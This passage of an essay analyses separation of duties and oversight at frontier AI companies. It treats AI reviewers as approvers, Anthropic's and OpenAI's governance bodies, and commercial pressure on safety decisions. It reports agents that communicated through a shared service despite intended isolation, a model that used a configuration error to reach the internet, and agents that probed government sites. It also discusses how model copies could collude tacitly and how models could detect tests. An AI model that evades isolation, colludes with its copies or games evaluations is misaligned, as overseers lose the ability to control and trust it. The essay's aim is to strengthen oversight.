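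This would cover the sophisticated insiders whom Anthropic left out of its security standard in 2025. But it is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations unilaterally, because a careful company that slows down alone may leave the lead to careless ones. That argument is weaker for this measure than for expensive security measures, because requiring a second person's consent before the chief executive can use an unrestricted model would take very little research time.

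At the same threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by staff. The AI would also look for training data or methods that depart from the constitution, the public document that describes how Claude should behave. That part matters for collusion because a few insiders who secretly trained a model to favour them would have an accomplice in every later decision the model took part in.

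Such a system can restrain a chief executive only if the chief executive doesn't control it. Alerts about senior staff should go directly to directors who aren't managers, and nobody should be able to change what the system looks for without those directors' consent. If the alerts go instead to a security team that reports to the person under suspicion, the logs will only help an investigator afterwards.

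### Whether an AI reviewer counts as a second party

An AI reviewer is an approver if its refusal stops an action. It adds separation of duties only if no single person can overrule it, rewrite its instructions or switch it off. If someone can, that person is the real second party. If the engineer requesting approval can edit the reviewer's prompt, the request has no second party.

The best argument for AI reviewers is that people can't check AI agents' actions fast enough, so most actions would otherwise go unreviewed. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI has set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem, and that during training its models perform large numbers of actions that no human looks at individually. If each agent took one action a minute, they would take 600,000 an hour. A person who spent ten seconds on each action could check 360 an hour, so the company would need about 1,700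 people working without a break.

An AI reviewer also reads the thousandth request as closely as the first, and it can work at any hour, including 3:15 in the morning, when somebody changed Grok's prompt. A junior engineer may hesitate to refuse a request from the chief executive for fear of losing a job or friends, but an AI reviewer doesn't face that risk.

An AI model has no career to lose, which also removes the usual penalties. In the collusion formula, F stands for something the approver fears losing, and it isn't clear what that would be for a model. A company can retrain or replace an AI reviewer that approves something dangerous, but nobody knows whether that prospect deters a model the way dismissal deters a person. The company therefore has to rely on how the model was trained, which is often what the safety review is meant to check.

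A reviewer's effectiveness depends heavily on what happens after it objects. OpenAI's Auto-Review, which checks Codex's actions for the company's staff, sends risky actions back to the user. This is a sensible protection against an agent that goes further than its user intended. But if the user can then approve the action, the person who assigned the task and wants it finished makes the final decision, with no check from anyone else.

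Blocking an action outright, as OpenAI's reviewer should do with attempts to disable monitoring, is much closer to a second party's veto. A company could extend this by sorting flagged actions by severity. The user could decide on risky changes to their own files, while someone on another team would decide on requests to copy weights or alter a safety test.

Actions that the AI reviewer considers safe raise a different problem. No person sees them, so the reviewer is their only approver, no matter how many people are available to examine the actions it flags.

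### AI reviewers that fail together

Unlike two employees, who have different educations and blind spots, two copies of one model have the same training and will often make the same mistakes when given the same evidence. In the earlier calculation, β, the share of misses with a common cause, may therefore be close to 1, so a company that added ten copies of a reviewer might gain almost nothing.

In one of OpenAI's October incidents, the subagent failed as a check because it misread the instruction the same way the agent did. In the other, the subagent made a separate judgement but lacked the authority to refuse.

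AI systems may also coordinate. 日本時事新聞 reported that before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents used a shared internal service as a message board, although the company had meant to keep them apart. These agents were taking a test, not approving decisions. But Kofman and Lawarrée's method works only if the two supervisors can't communicate, and OpenAI failed to prevent communication between agents it believed were isolated.

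Copies of one model might be able to collude without exchanging messages. In the table above, a supervisor does better by telling the truth whatever the other does, but this assumes that each chooses separately. A model that reviews work alongside its own copy can expect the copy to reason as it does and give the same report. In effect, it would then be choosing between both reviewers lying, which gets them 5 each, and both telling the truth, which gets them nothing. The reward and the penalty apply only when the reports differ, so they would do little to keep such a pair honest.

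Human and AI approvers may also rely on the same evidence. Anthropic warns that by the time AI can do most research, AI systems may have produced much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments. A human approver is then only partly independent of the AI reviewer, since both may be reading a summary that another copy of the reviewer's model wrote.

A company can reduce these shared failures by using a reviewer model from another developer and giving it the original records instead of the agent's account of them. Models from different developers can still share failures because they train on much of the same public text, and sending confidential records to a competitor's model creates a security risk. A small model that the company trains separately for one task may be a better choice when secrecy matters.

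One large advantage of AI reviewers over human ones is that a company can test them thousands of times. Suppose it plants 1,000 flaws and each of two reviewers misses 100. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same flaw about 10 times, so the second reviewer would catch about 90 of the flaws the first missed. If both miss 60, the second catches only 40 of them, and β, the estimated share of misses with a common cause, is about 0.58. The company can then try other pairs, including a person and a model, and keep the pair with the fewest shared misses.

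Tests with planted flaws will overstate how well reviewers perform if the reviewers behave better when they recognise a test, and Anthropic expects that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. The test requests should therefore resemble real ones as closely as possible, and the company should compare the results with what human auditors find in a random sample of real approvals. Requests to copy weights, release a major model or restart one after a serious incident are few enough for two people to decide. An AI reviewer can still help with these as a third party that can block the action but whose approval never replaces a person's.

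## Reporting lines and the power to appoint and dismiss

Two approvers can fail to act independently even if they don't collude. If both answer to an executive who wants to release a model, each has a reason to approve it, because the executive influences their pay, their promotion and whether they keep their jobs. The executive may not need to mention this influence for it to affect their decisions.

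This pressure can cost more protection than the second approver adds. Suppose, as before, that each approver misses 20% of serious flaws and their errors are independent, so together they miss 4%. Suppose also that their superior insists on releasing 30% of the flawed models, and both then sign. The share of flawed models that gets through is:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.04 = 0.328

A single approver whom the executive couldn't pressure would let through only 20% of flawed models. With these error rates, one independent approver stops more of them than two dependent approvers do if the executive insists on approval for more than one flawed model in six.

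One can judge how independent an approver is by asking who appoints, pays and can dismiss them, and what information they see. The answers indicate whether the approver can refuse without risking their position or pay, and whether they will know enough to recognize when they should refuse.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows little about the options will usually accept a well-informed subordinate's proposal, which gives the subordinate real authority.

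In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which projects are worthwhile. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A superior who succeeds picks the project they prefer. If only the subordinate succeeds, the superior accepts the subordinate's choice, as long as their interests are similar enough that the superior prefers that project to doing nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e.

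Suppose a company's part-time directors must approve each model release. They assess the risks for themselves 20% of the time, while the managers who propose the release understand them 90% of the time. The managers then effectively make 72% of the decisions (0.8 × 0.9), even though the directors have the veto. If the directors hire their own experts and can then assess the risks 60% of the time, the managers' share falls to 36% (0.4 × 0.9).

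In this model, closer supervision gives subordinates less reason to investigate, because they get their way only when their superior is uninformed. This matters for an AI company, which needs its engineers to look hard for problems. But engineers also investigate because they need the AI system to work, so the effect may be smaller than the model predicts.

Aghion and Tirole add that subordinates gain real authority when their superior is overloaded or the decision is urgent. A board that receives a long risk report two days before a launch is overloaded and has to decide urgently.

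### Challenger and Columbia

Subordinates with expert knowledge have little real authority if their superiors can overrule them or replace their signatures with someone else's. The night before the Challenger launch in January 1986, Morton Thiokol's managers met privately after the company's engineers had advised against launching in the cold. Jerald Mason, a senior executive, told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had supported the engineers, then agreed to the launch.

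Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so a vice-president in Utah signed it. McDonald later told the presidential commission what had happened. Thiokol demoted him, then reinstated him after members of Congress protested.

The commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' original recommendation. It also criticised the NASA centre that managed the boosters for having its safety staff report to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the discussion with Thiokol.

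Seventeen years later, a piece of foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers did not pursue the requests, and the shuttle broke up on its return. The board that investigated the accident recommended an independent technical authority, which would set the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body that could waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

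At an AI company, the equivalent would be an approver with a budget that product managers can't cut and the sole right to grant exemptions from safety requirements. This approver would have a harder job than its NASA counterpart, because engineers know much more about testing a rubber seal than about testing whether a model is deceptive. The two NASA accidents show that experts inside an organisation can identify a danger and still fail to stop it, but two cases at one agency can't show how often such an authority would stop a bad decision.

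### An auditor who answers to the board

Many companies divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model, which Schuett recommends for AI developers. The first line consists of the teams that provide the product and manage its risks day to day. The second line advises and challenges them. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the first two are doing their jobs and reports to the board of directors instead of management.

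At an AI company, the researchers who train a model belong to the first line, and a risk officer or safety committee belongs to the second. Both lines usually answer to the chief executive. Internal auditors also work for the company, but the chief executive should not be able to edit their report before the directors read it.

Schuett argues that internal auditors could find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. He also acknowledges that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that success depends on individual auditors recognising bad practices.

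Internal auditors, however, recommend changes rather than approve decisions. Barings' auditors recommended taking the back office away from Leeson, but the bank left him in charge of it. An audit therefore protects a company only if the directors act on its findings.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of the model itself, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and of the way the company makes decisions. Testing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists and can delay releases, and its results soon go out of date. Auditing decisions costs the least and stays useful the longest, because a company changes its lines of authority less often than its models.

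An audit of decisions is the most useful kind for checking separation of duties. It would cover release approvals and the power to override them. For example, auditors could take the last ten exemptions from review and find out who requested each one, who approved it, and whether the approver had seen any evidence that the requester did not supply.

How often to audit is harder to decide. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a fault that appears just after an annual audit could affect three releases before the next audit. More frequent audits would find the fault sooner but take more of the safety teams' time. A company could audit the rules once a year and a sample of decisions every quarter.

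Auditors also need access to secrets. An outside firm is more independent than employees but creates another way for information to leak. Gomez and colleagues favour a hybrid, in which an internal chief audit executive works with outside specialists and gives each only the access they need. To prevent capture, the directors should set that executive's pay and approve any dismissal.

Most companies' published frameworks describe little of this. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. On governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, the median was 20%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. This 55-point gap was the largest in the study, possibly because companies can borrow governance methods from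 other industries but are still developing ways to analyse AI risk.

The study also found that many frameworks do not make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Even a company with a high score could have a timid risk officer. But adding a veto is easier than developing a missing scientific method, and competitors have published examples to copy.

### Anthropic's risk officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves models, oversees the resources for carrying out the company's safety framework, and reviews major contracts for consistency with it. Anthropic describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff" but does not specify in the framework who appoints or dismisses the officer. Unless another rule prevents it, the chief executive could presumably replace an RSO who refused approval.

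Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over as RSO in 2024 from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. A founder is harder to intimidate than a junior risk manager, understands the models, and can expect colleagues to listen. But a founder is also likely to own a lot of shares and to have worked closely with the chief executive for years. Both RSOs may have been willing to refuse, but their seniority does not make them independent.

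Anthropic staff who think the company has broken its safety framework can report it anonymously, and the company promises to investigate and to protect them from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on these reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised reporting policy that also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. This should help people who notice something odd but don't want to accuse anyone.

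If a report concerns the RSO, at least one recipient must be a director. The framework has no equivalent rule for reports about the chief executive. Someone with such a concern may have to report it to the RSO or another executive, both of whom probably answer to the chief executive they would be investigating. Extending the rule to reports about the chief executive would close this gap.

### The trust that elects Anthropic's directors

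The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is Anthropic's main protection against a chief executive who controls every approver. The trust can choose most of the directors, who can replace the chief executive, but it does not manage the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how the trust's power was to grow from choosing one of five directors to choosing two and then three.

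By October 2026, Anthropic's board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four of them. But one of those four had been vacant since a director resigned in May, according to the blogger loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Until the trust filled that seat, its three directors could not outvote the other three. If the six directors split evenly, the chief executive has the deciding vote, barring a conflict of interest.

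The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so management does not choose them. A trustee who displeases the chief executive needs only the support of the other trustees to stay. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees and arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. When Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, it said that two of the founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, had finished their terms.

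Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public would change the trust's position. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company's filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust would keep its power to elect and remove a majority of the directors, but a company owned by seven co-founders, including the chief executive, would get 50.1% of the votes on general matters and on the election of the other directors. Ben Mann, an eighth person whom Anthropic calls a co-founder, is not a member of that company, according to Dina (2026) in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

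This is a form of separation of duties, because the founders run the company and the trust picks most of the directors who supervise them. But a founder who is both RSO and a member of the founders' company would help elect some of the directors who oversee the RSO's work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it included a failsafe that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. There is a good argument for some failsafe, because the trustees elect each other and nobody else could remove them if they became incompetent or corrupt. But here the people the trust is supposed to restrain would lead the vote against it.

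Founders need their employees' support, which limits their power if employees are willing to oppose them. Employees may be unwilling, since their pay and shares also depend on the company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, pressure from staff and investors brought him back within five days.

Outsiders can't assess the failsafe properly without seeing the trust agreement. In early October, loops noted that Anthropic had not published that agreement or a separate voting agreement that may restrict which directors the trust can choose, though both might be published during the share sale.

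The trustees' real authority depends on what they know. Anthropic's April 2026 changes gave them regular briefings, the right to request an outside review of a risk report, and the power to approve the choice of reviewers. These changes help because trustees who rely only on management's account are in the same position as the uninformed directors in Aghion and Tirole's model. But the trustees normally receive a report after the chief executive and the RSO have approved it, so a review they request then would come too late to affect that approval.

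The trustees can also veto decisions that rely on a marginal risk argument. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the veto as applying if a decision is even partly based on that argument, which would protect the trustees better than the "major role" test in the July text.

It is less clear whether the trustees would use their power to stop a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members have experience in national security, public policy and social enterprise as well as AI safety, which may make them better at choosing directors than at judging a disputed evaluation. They could hire a small technical staff to help them judge evaluations.

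### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) are company leaders, so they depend on management for their jobs and pay. They see the full reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, which may give them considerable real authority over a busy chief executive. But an executive who has already made up their mind can overrule the group and influence who belongs to it next year.

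When OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, chief executive Sam Altman was one of the four directors on it, so he was helping to oversee his own safety decisions. In September 2024, Altman left and OpenAI made the SSC an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

The conditions that the attorneys general of Delaware and California set for OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 helped to separate its Safety and Security Committee from the operating company. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the operating company's directors and can remove them. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. However, when the restructuring took effect, most of the Foundation's other directors sat on both boards, including Sam Altman, the company's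 chief executive. The committee therefore answered to a board that included the person whose decisions it was most likely to question.

OpenAI also assigns oversight of severe risks under EU rules to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. A parent company can normally replace its subsidiary's directors, so this adds another group of readers but probably not an independent approver.

| | Appointed by | Pay and finances | Who can remove members | What it sees |
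|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSO | Not specified in the framework | Anthropic employee | Presumably the chief executive or board | Full risk reports and internal feedback |
| LTBT | Existing trustees | No financial interest in Anthropic intended | Trustees, by not re-electing a member; shareholders can change the trust | Approved reports, briefings, and outside reviews on request |
| SAG | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI employees | OpenAI's leadership | Reports on abilities and safeguards |
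| SSC | OpenAI Foundation's board | Part-time directors | OpenAI Foundation's board | Mostly what managers provide |

Management can most easily remove the two groups that see the most evidence. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) are harder to remove, but they depend on others for their information. Neither company has published an arrangement that gives one body both independence and direct access to the evidence.

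### The safety teams OpenAI broke up

A company can also remove a critic by reorganising the critic's team, without dismissing anyone. OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members more deeply across its research to help reach its safety goals.

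In October 2024 OpenAI also broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI, and moved its members to other teams. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving the company. He said that no leading AI company was ready for such AI, but that he was leaving mainly to publish more freely and be more independent, so management did not simply remove a critic. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team and called the change a routine reorganisation. OpenAI disputes a later report that it disbanded its preparedness team.

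None of these teams is known to have had a veto over releases, so breaking them up did not remove an approver. Their members may also have done equally good work elsewhere in the company. But the reorganisations show that OpenAI's management could dissolve a safety team. Managers can also weaken a research team without cutting its salaries, as Leike's complaint illustrates, because safety researchers need computing power to run their tests.

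### Whether safety staff belong inside the hierarchy

OpenAI's reason for integrating its safety researchers is serious. Someone who works with the team training a model can notice a problem in the first week and suggest a fix, while an independent approver may see only the finished model and a report. Colleagues are also more likely to confide in someone who helps them than in an inspector. A separate safety department might make engineers less careful if they start to see safety as somebody else's job.

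Insiders can also have more influence than outside directors. By Mira Murati's account, she got a model reviewed because she was senior enough to check Sam Altman's claim that it was exempt. An outside director might never have heard about the claim.

But insiders who have influence because of a good relationship with the chief executive lose it when that relationship ends. The shuttle engineers worked inside the hierarchy and knew more than the managers who overruled them, but they could not stop either flight. Insiders' knowledge is a strong reason to involve them in the work, but it does little to justify letting their superior alone decide whether their objection counts.

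A company can have both embedded and independent safety staff. Most can work within the research teams and answer to the same managers as everyone else. A smaller, independent group should have the power to refuse approval and its own budget for staff and computing power, and its head should report to non-executive directors. The embedded staff should be able to take a concern to that group without asking their manager first. Some people could rotate between the two, so that the approvers keep their technical knowledge, as long as nobody judges a model they helped to build.

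The chief executive could still argue with the group's head and ask the directors to replace the head. But the directors would first have to hear the head's side, and any model the head had refused to approve should stay on hold until they decided. Otherwise, a chief executive could dismiss the head and have a successor approve the model the next day.

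## Commercial pressure on approvers

Commercial pressure can defeat a control even when everyone follows the procedure. A group that can refuse to approve a model still needs time to find its flaws, and it faces the consequences of refusing. The company can also usually rewrite the rule that gives the group this power.

### Less time to check

According to unnamed sources cited in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024), OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. OpenAI responded to similar reports that year by saying it had not cut corners on its safety process, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both accounts may be true, since testers can finish every required test in nine days and still have no time to investigate an odd result.

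The protection lost to a deadline depends on how quickly testers find flaws. Suppose four weeks of testing would catch 80% of serious flaws, and each day catches the same share of those still hidden. If a deadline cut testing to nine days, about 60% would still be hidden (0.2^(9/28) ≈ 0.60), three times as many as after four weeks. The difference would probably be smaller in practice, because good testers run their most revealing tests first. Adding a second approver would do little to make up for the lost testing, since both approvers would be reading the same unfinished results.

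OpenAI's work on Astra in 2026 shows what evaluators can do with more time. On 7 August, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. It took another 25 days to reach a firm conclusion. Astra had a perfect score on an existing test of attacks on known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. In expert-led assessments, the model also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack. Much of this work would have been hard to fit into nine days.

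Testing deadlines did not ease after GPT-4o. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had less than a week to check another major OpenAI model. By then OpenAI had decided to rely more on automated tests, which can keep up with frequent releases, and to add slower expert studies when the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) asks for them. Automated tests save a lot of time in checking for known dangers, but they only cover dangers that someone has already thought of.

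Meyer reported that before Mira Murati left OpenAI in 2024, she often had to settle arguments between its safety researchers and its commercial team. A fixed launch date favours the commercial side, because the model goes out unless somebody stops it. A company could start the testing period only when testers receive the final version, and let only the approvers shorten it. It should also avoid announcing a launch date before they approve the release.

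### The price of refusing

With the losses assumed earlier, 10,000 for missing a serious flaw and 100 for blocking a sound model, an approver should refuse whenever the chance of a flaw is above about 1%. If a competitor is about to launch and the loss from blocking a sound model is 2,000 instead, that threshold rises to about 17% (2,000 ÷ 12,000).

But much of that extra cost may not be a loss to society, since customers who leave the company can buy from its competitor. The company also bears only part of the harm from a bad release. If it bears 1,000 of the 10,000, an approver who considers only the company's interests will refuse only when the chance of a flaw exceeds 67% (2,000 ÷ 3,000). That approver could be honest and competent and still approve a model that probably has a serious flaw.

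Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, wrote when he left that AI companies cut corners partly because their private interests differ from society's, and partly because they struggle to make credible safety commitments or to verify each other's.

In early 2026, Anthropic rejected the US Defense Department's demands about how the military could use Claude. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use. Anthropic also benefited from refusing, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days, according to *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will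 Race Rivals*, a summary of Axios' reporting. Because a refusal can also be good for business, it is harder to tell why a company refused.

Individuals can also lose money for speaking up. Under OpenAI's exit agreements until 2024, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, said he gave up his shares to avoid being bound by the agreement. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he hadn't known about the clause and that it should never have existed (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The threat of losing shares can keep people quiet even if the company never takes them back. In its February 2026 framework, Anthropic promises not to use such agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

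### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

A major test of an approver's power at an AI company came on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board controlled the business, and its power to dismiss him was formally stronger than a veto over any single model. Altman returned five days later, and of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

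Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety over OpenAI's, and she said Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her out. The board was already discussing his dismissal. She denied that an advance in the technology had frightened the directors.

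Testimony in the 2026 trial largely supported this account of the board's motives. Bloomberg Government reported that former directors cited concerns about Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Ilya Sutskever, another of the four, testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year. This testimony is good evidence of why they acted, though it comes from people who lost the dispute and doesn't prove that every accusation was true.

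The people who opposed the dismissal had a lot to lose. Investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman a job and was ready to hire any OpenAI staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned.

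On one reading, the board's power to dismiss the chief executive meant little because it could not make staff stay. Microsoft's offer meant that they could leave together and still have jobs. If the board had insisted, it might have been left with a company that had no employees. Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, concluded in 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

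On the other reading, the board used a real power badly. It announced only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, gave Microsoft almost no warning, and offered the staff no evidence they could judge. Some staff might have accepted a documented safety decision, but the board asked them to accept the sudden loss of a popular leader without an explanation. Some probably signed the letter out of loyalty or because they feared the company would collapse, so the signatures don't show how many signers cared mainly about the share sale.

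Both readings fit the events, and one case can't show which is right. A board that suspects its chief executive of misleading it also has a reason to act in secret, which makes it hard to prepare staff and investors. But the directors had dismissed a person, and nobody had asked them to stop a particular model. Delaying one release is much less disruptive, and staff can see the reason for it. Zico Kolter's testimony that managers accepted two requested delays without pushback suggests that this narrower power can work at the same company. The consequences of refusing depend on what the approver refuses, so a board may get more use from the power to delay a model for two weeks than from its right to dismiss the chief executive.

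### Rules that depend on competitors

A company can also avoid a refusal by changing the rule that would require one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made some of their safeguards depend on what their competitors do.

In April 2025, OpenAI added its marginal risk rule, which allows it to weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI reasoned that such a release raises the risk to everyone and that its own safeguards then achieve less. Its safeguards must still be more protective than the competitor's, a condition meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

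That condition still allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a lot. Suppose they stop 95% of attempts at serious misuse and a careless competitor's stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its own rate to 55% and still be more protective. The main restraint would be its own judgement of whether the change meaningfully increased overall risk. The SAG also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it makes an ordinary assessment of a model's safeguards, and it doesn't have to announce how much difference this made.

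Anthropic had described its safety framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell short. In February 2026, it dropped that language. It kept some promises that apply whatever competitors do, such as maintaining existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but turned the more demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry.

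Anthropic's main reason was that a careful company that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research while careless ones set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund give a second reason in their analysis for GovAI. Crossing a threshold under the old rules could trigger very expensive measures or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

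That incentive existed when Anthropic surveyed its staff about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The rewrite came the same month and removed the threshold that the survey was meant to show the model hadn't crossed. To cross the new, much higher threshold, a model must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic no longer has to argue about whether a model matches an entry-level researcher, but it also no longer promises the detailed safety argument that crossing the old threshold required. Anthropic made the change as its models were approaching the old threshold, though the timing doesn't prove that commercial pressure was the cause.

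Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can dramatically speed up research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Anthropic makes no promise to delay if a competitor is close behind and careless, which it considers likely.

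The two companies' rules differ most when nobody knows what a competitor is doing. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a competitor has acted dangerously before it weakens its own safeguards, so it keeps them in place when it is unsure. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence about its competitors, and can otherwise continue. AI companies keep their best models secret, and Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell which situation applies. OpenAI's rule is therefore safer as written, though the company has been rewriting its framework since August 2026 and may change the rule.

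Williams and Freund of GovAI first reacted badly to Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, then became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy already had an escape clause. The clause first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, but the second version broadened it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Retaining a promise that Anthropic expected to escape would have encouraged it to understate how much risk it was adding. Williams and Freund thought it better to admit the limits and publish regular risk reports.

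They also saw drawbacks. Breaking the promise would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning that might have pushed others to act. If Anthropic instead reports high risk and then justifies a release, the warning will have less effect. Other companies may copy the weaker promise without the new reports. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could still have promised, with little downside, minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level of ability.

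Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, blamed the companies for the AI race, telling Axios that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic's framework does recommend outside regulation, so the dispute is partly about how hard the company has worked for it.

Anthropic's argument depends on how much a company loses by pausing alone. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training while Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI still launched Astra in September, which shows that a leading company can survive a short pause, but no company has tried the long pause that concerned Anthropic.

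### Restraint in 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. On 28 August, it restarted the largest run it had been holding back.

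The pause may not show that a written rule overcame commercial pressure. OpenAI's framework required a halt at the "Critical" threshold, but OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until August. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the start of the first pause to July, after the Hugging Face break-in became public. The break-in therefore probably did more than the rule to start the pause, although OpenAI said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident alone.

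OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to Condon, OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. If training had already stopped on the 20th, as OpenAI later said, the disclosure cannot have caused the pause, though managers may have known that bad publicity was coming.

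On 28 September OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company wanted to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Customers pay for persistence, so OpenAI gave up a commercial advantage, at least for a time.

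A company may leave a model unreleased for reasons other than safety. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, which appeared to be stronger than its best public one. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release. Its staff were using Model 2 heavily, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic gave a clearer example of restraint later, when it said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

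### Staff doubts about unreleased models

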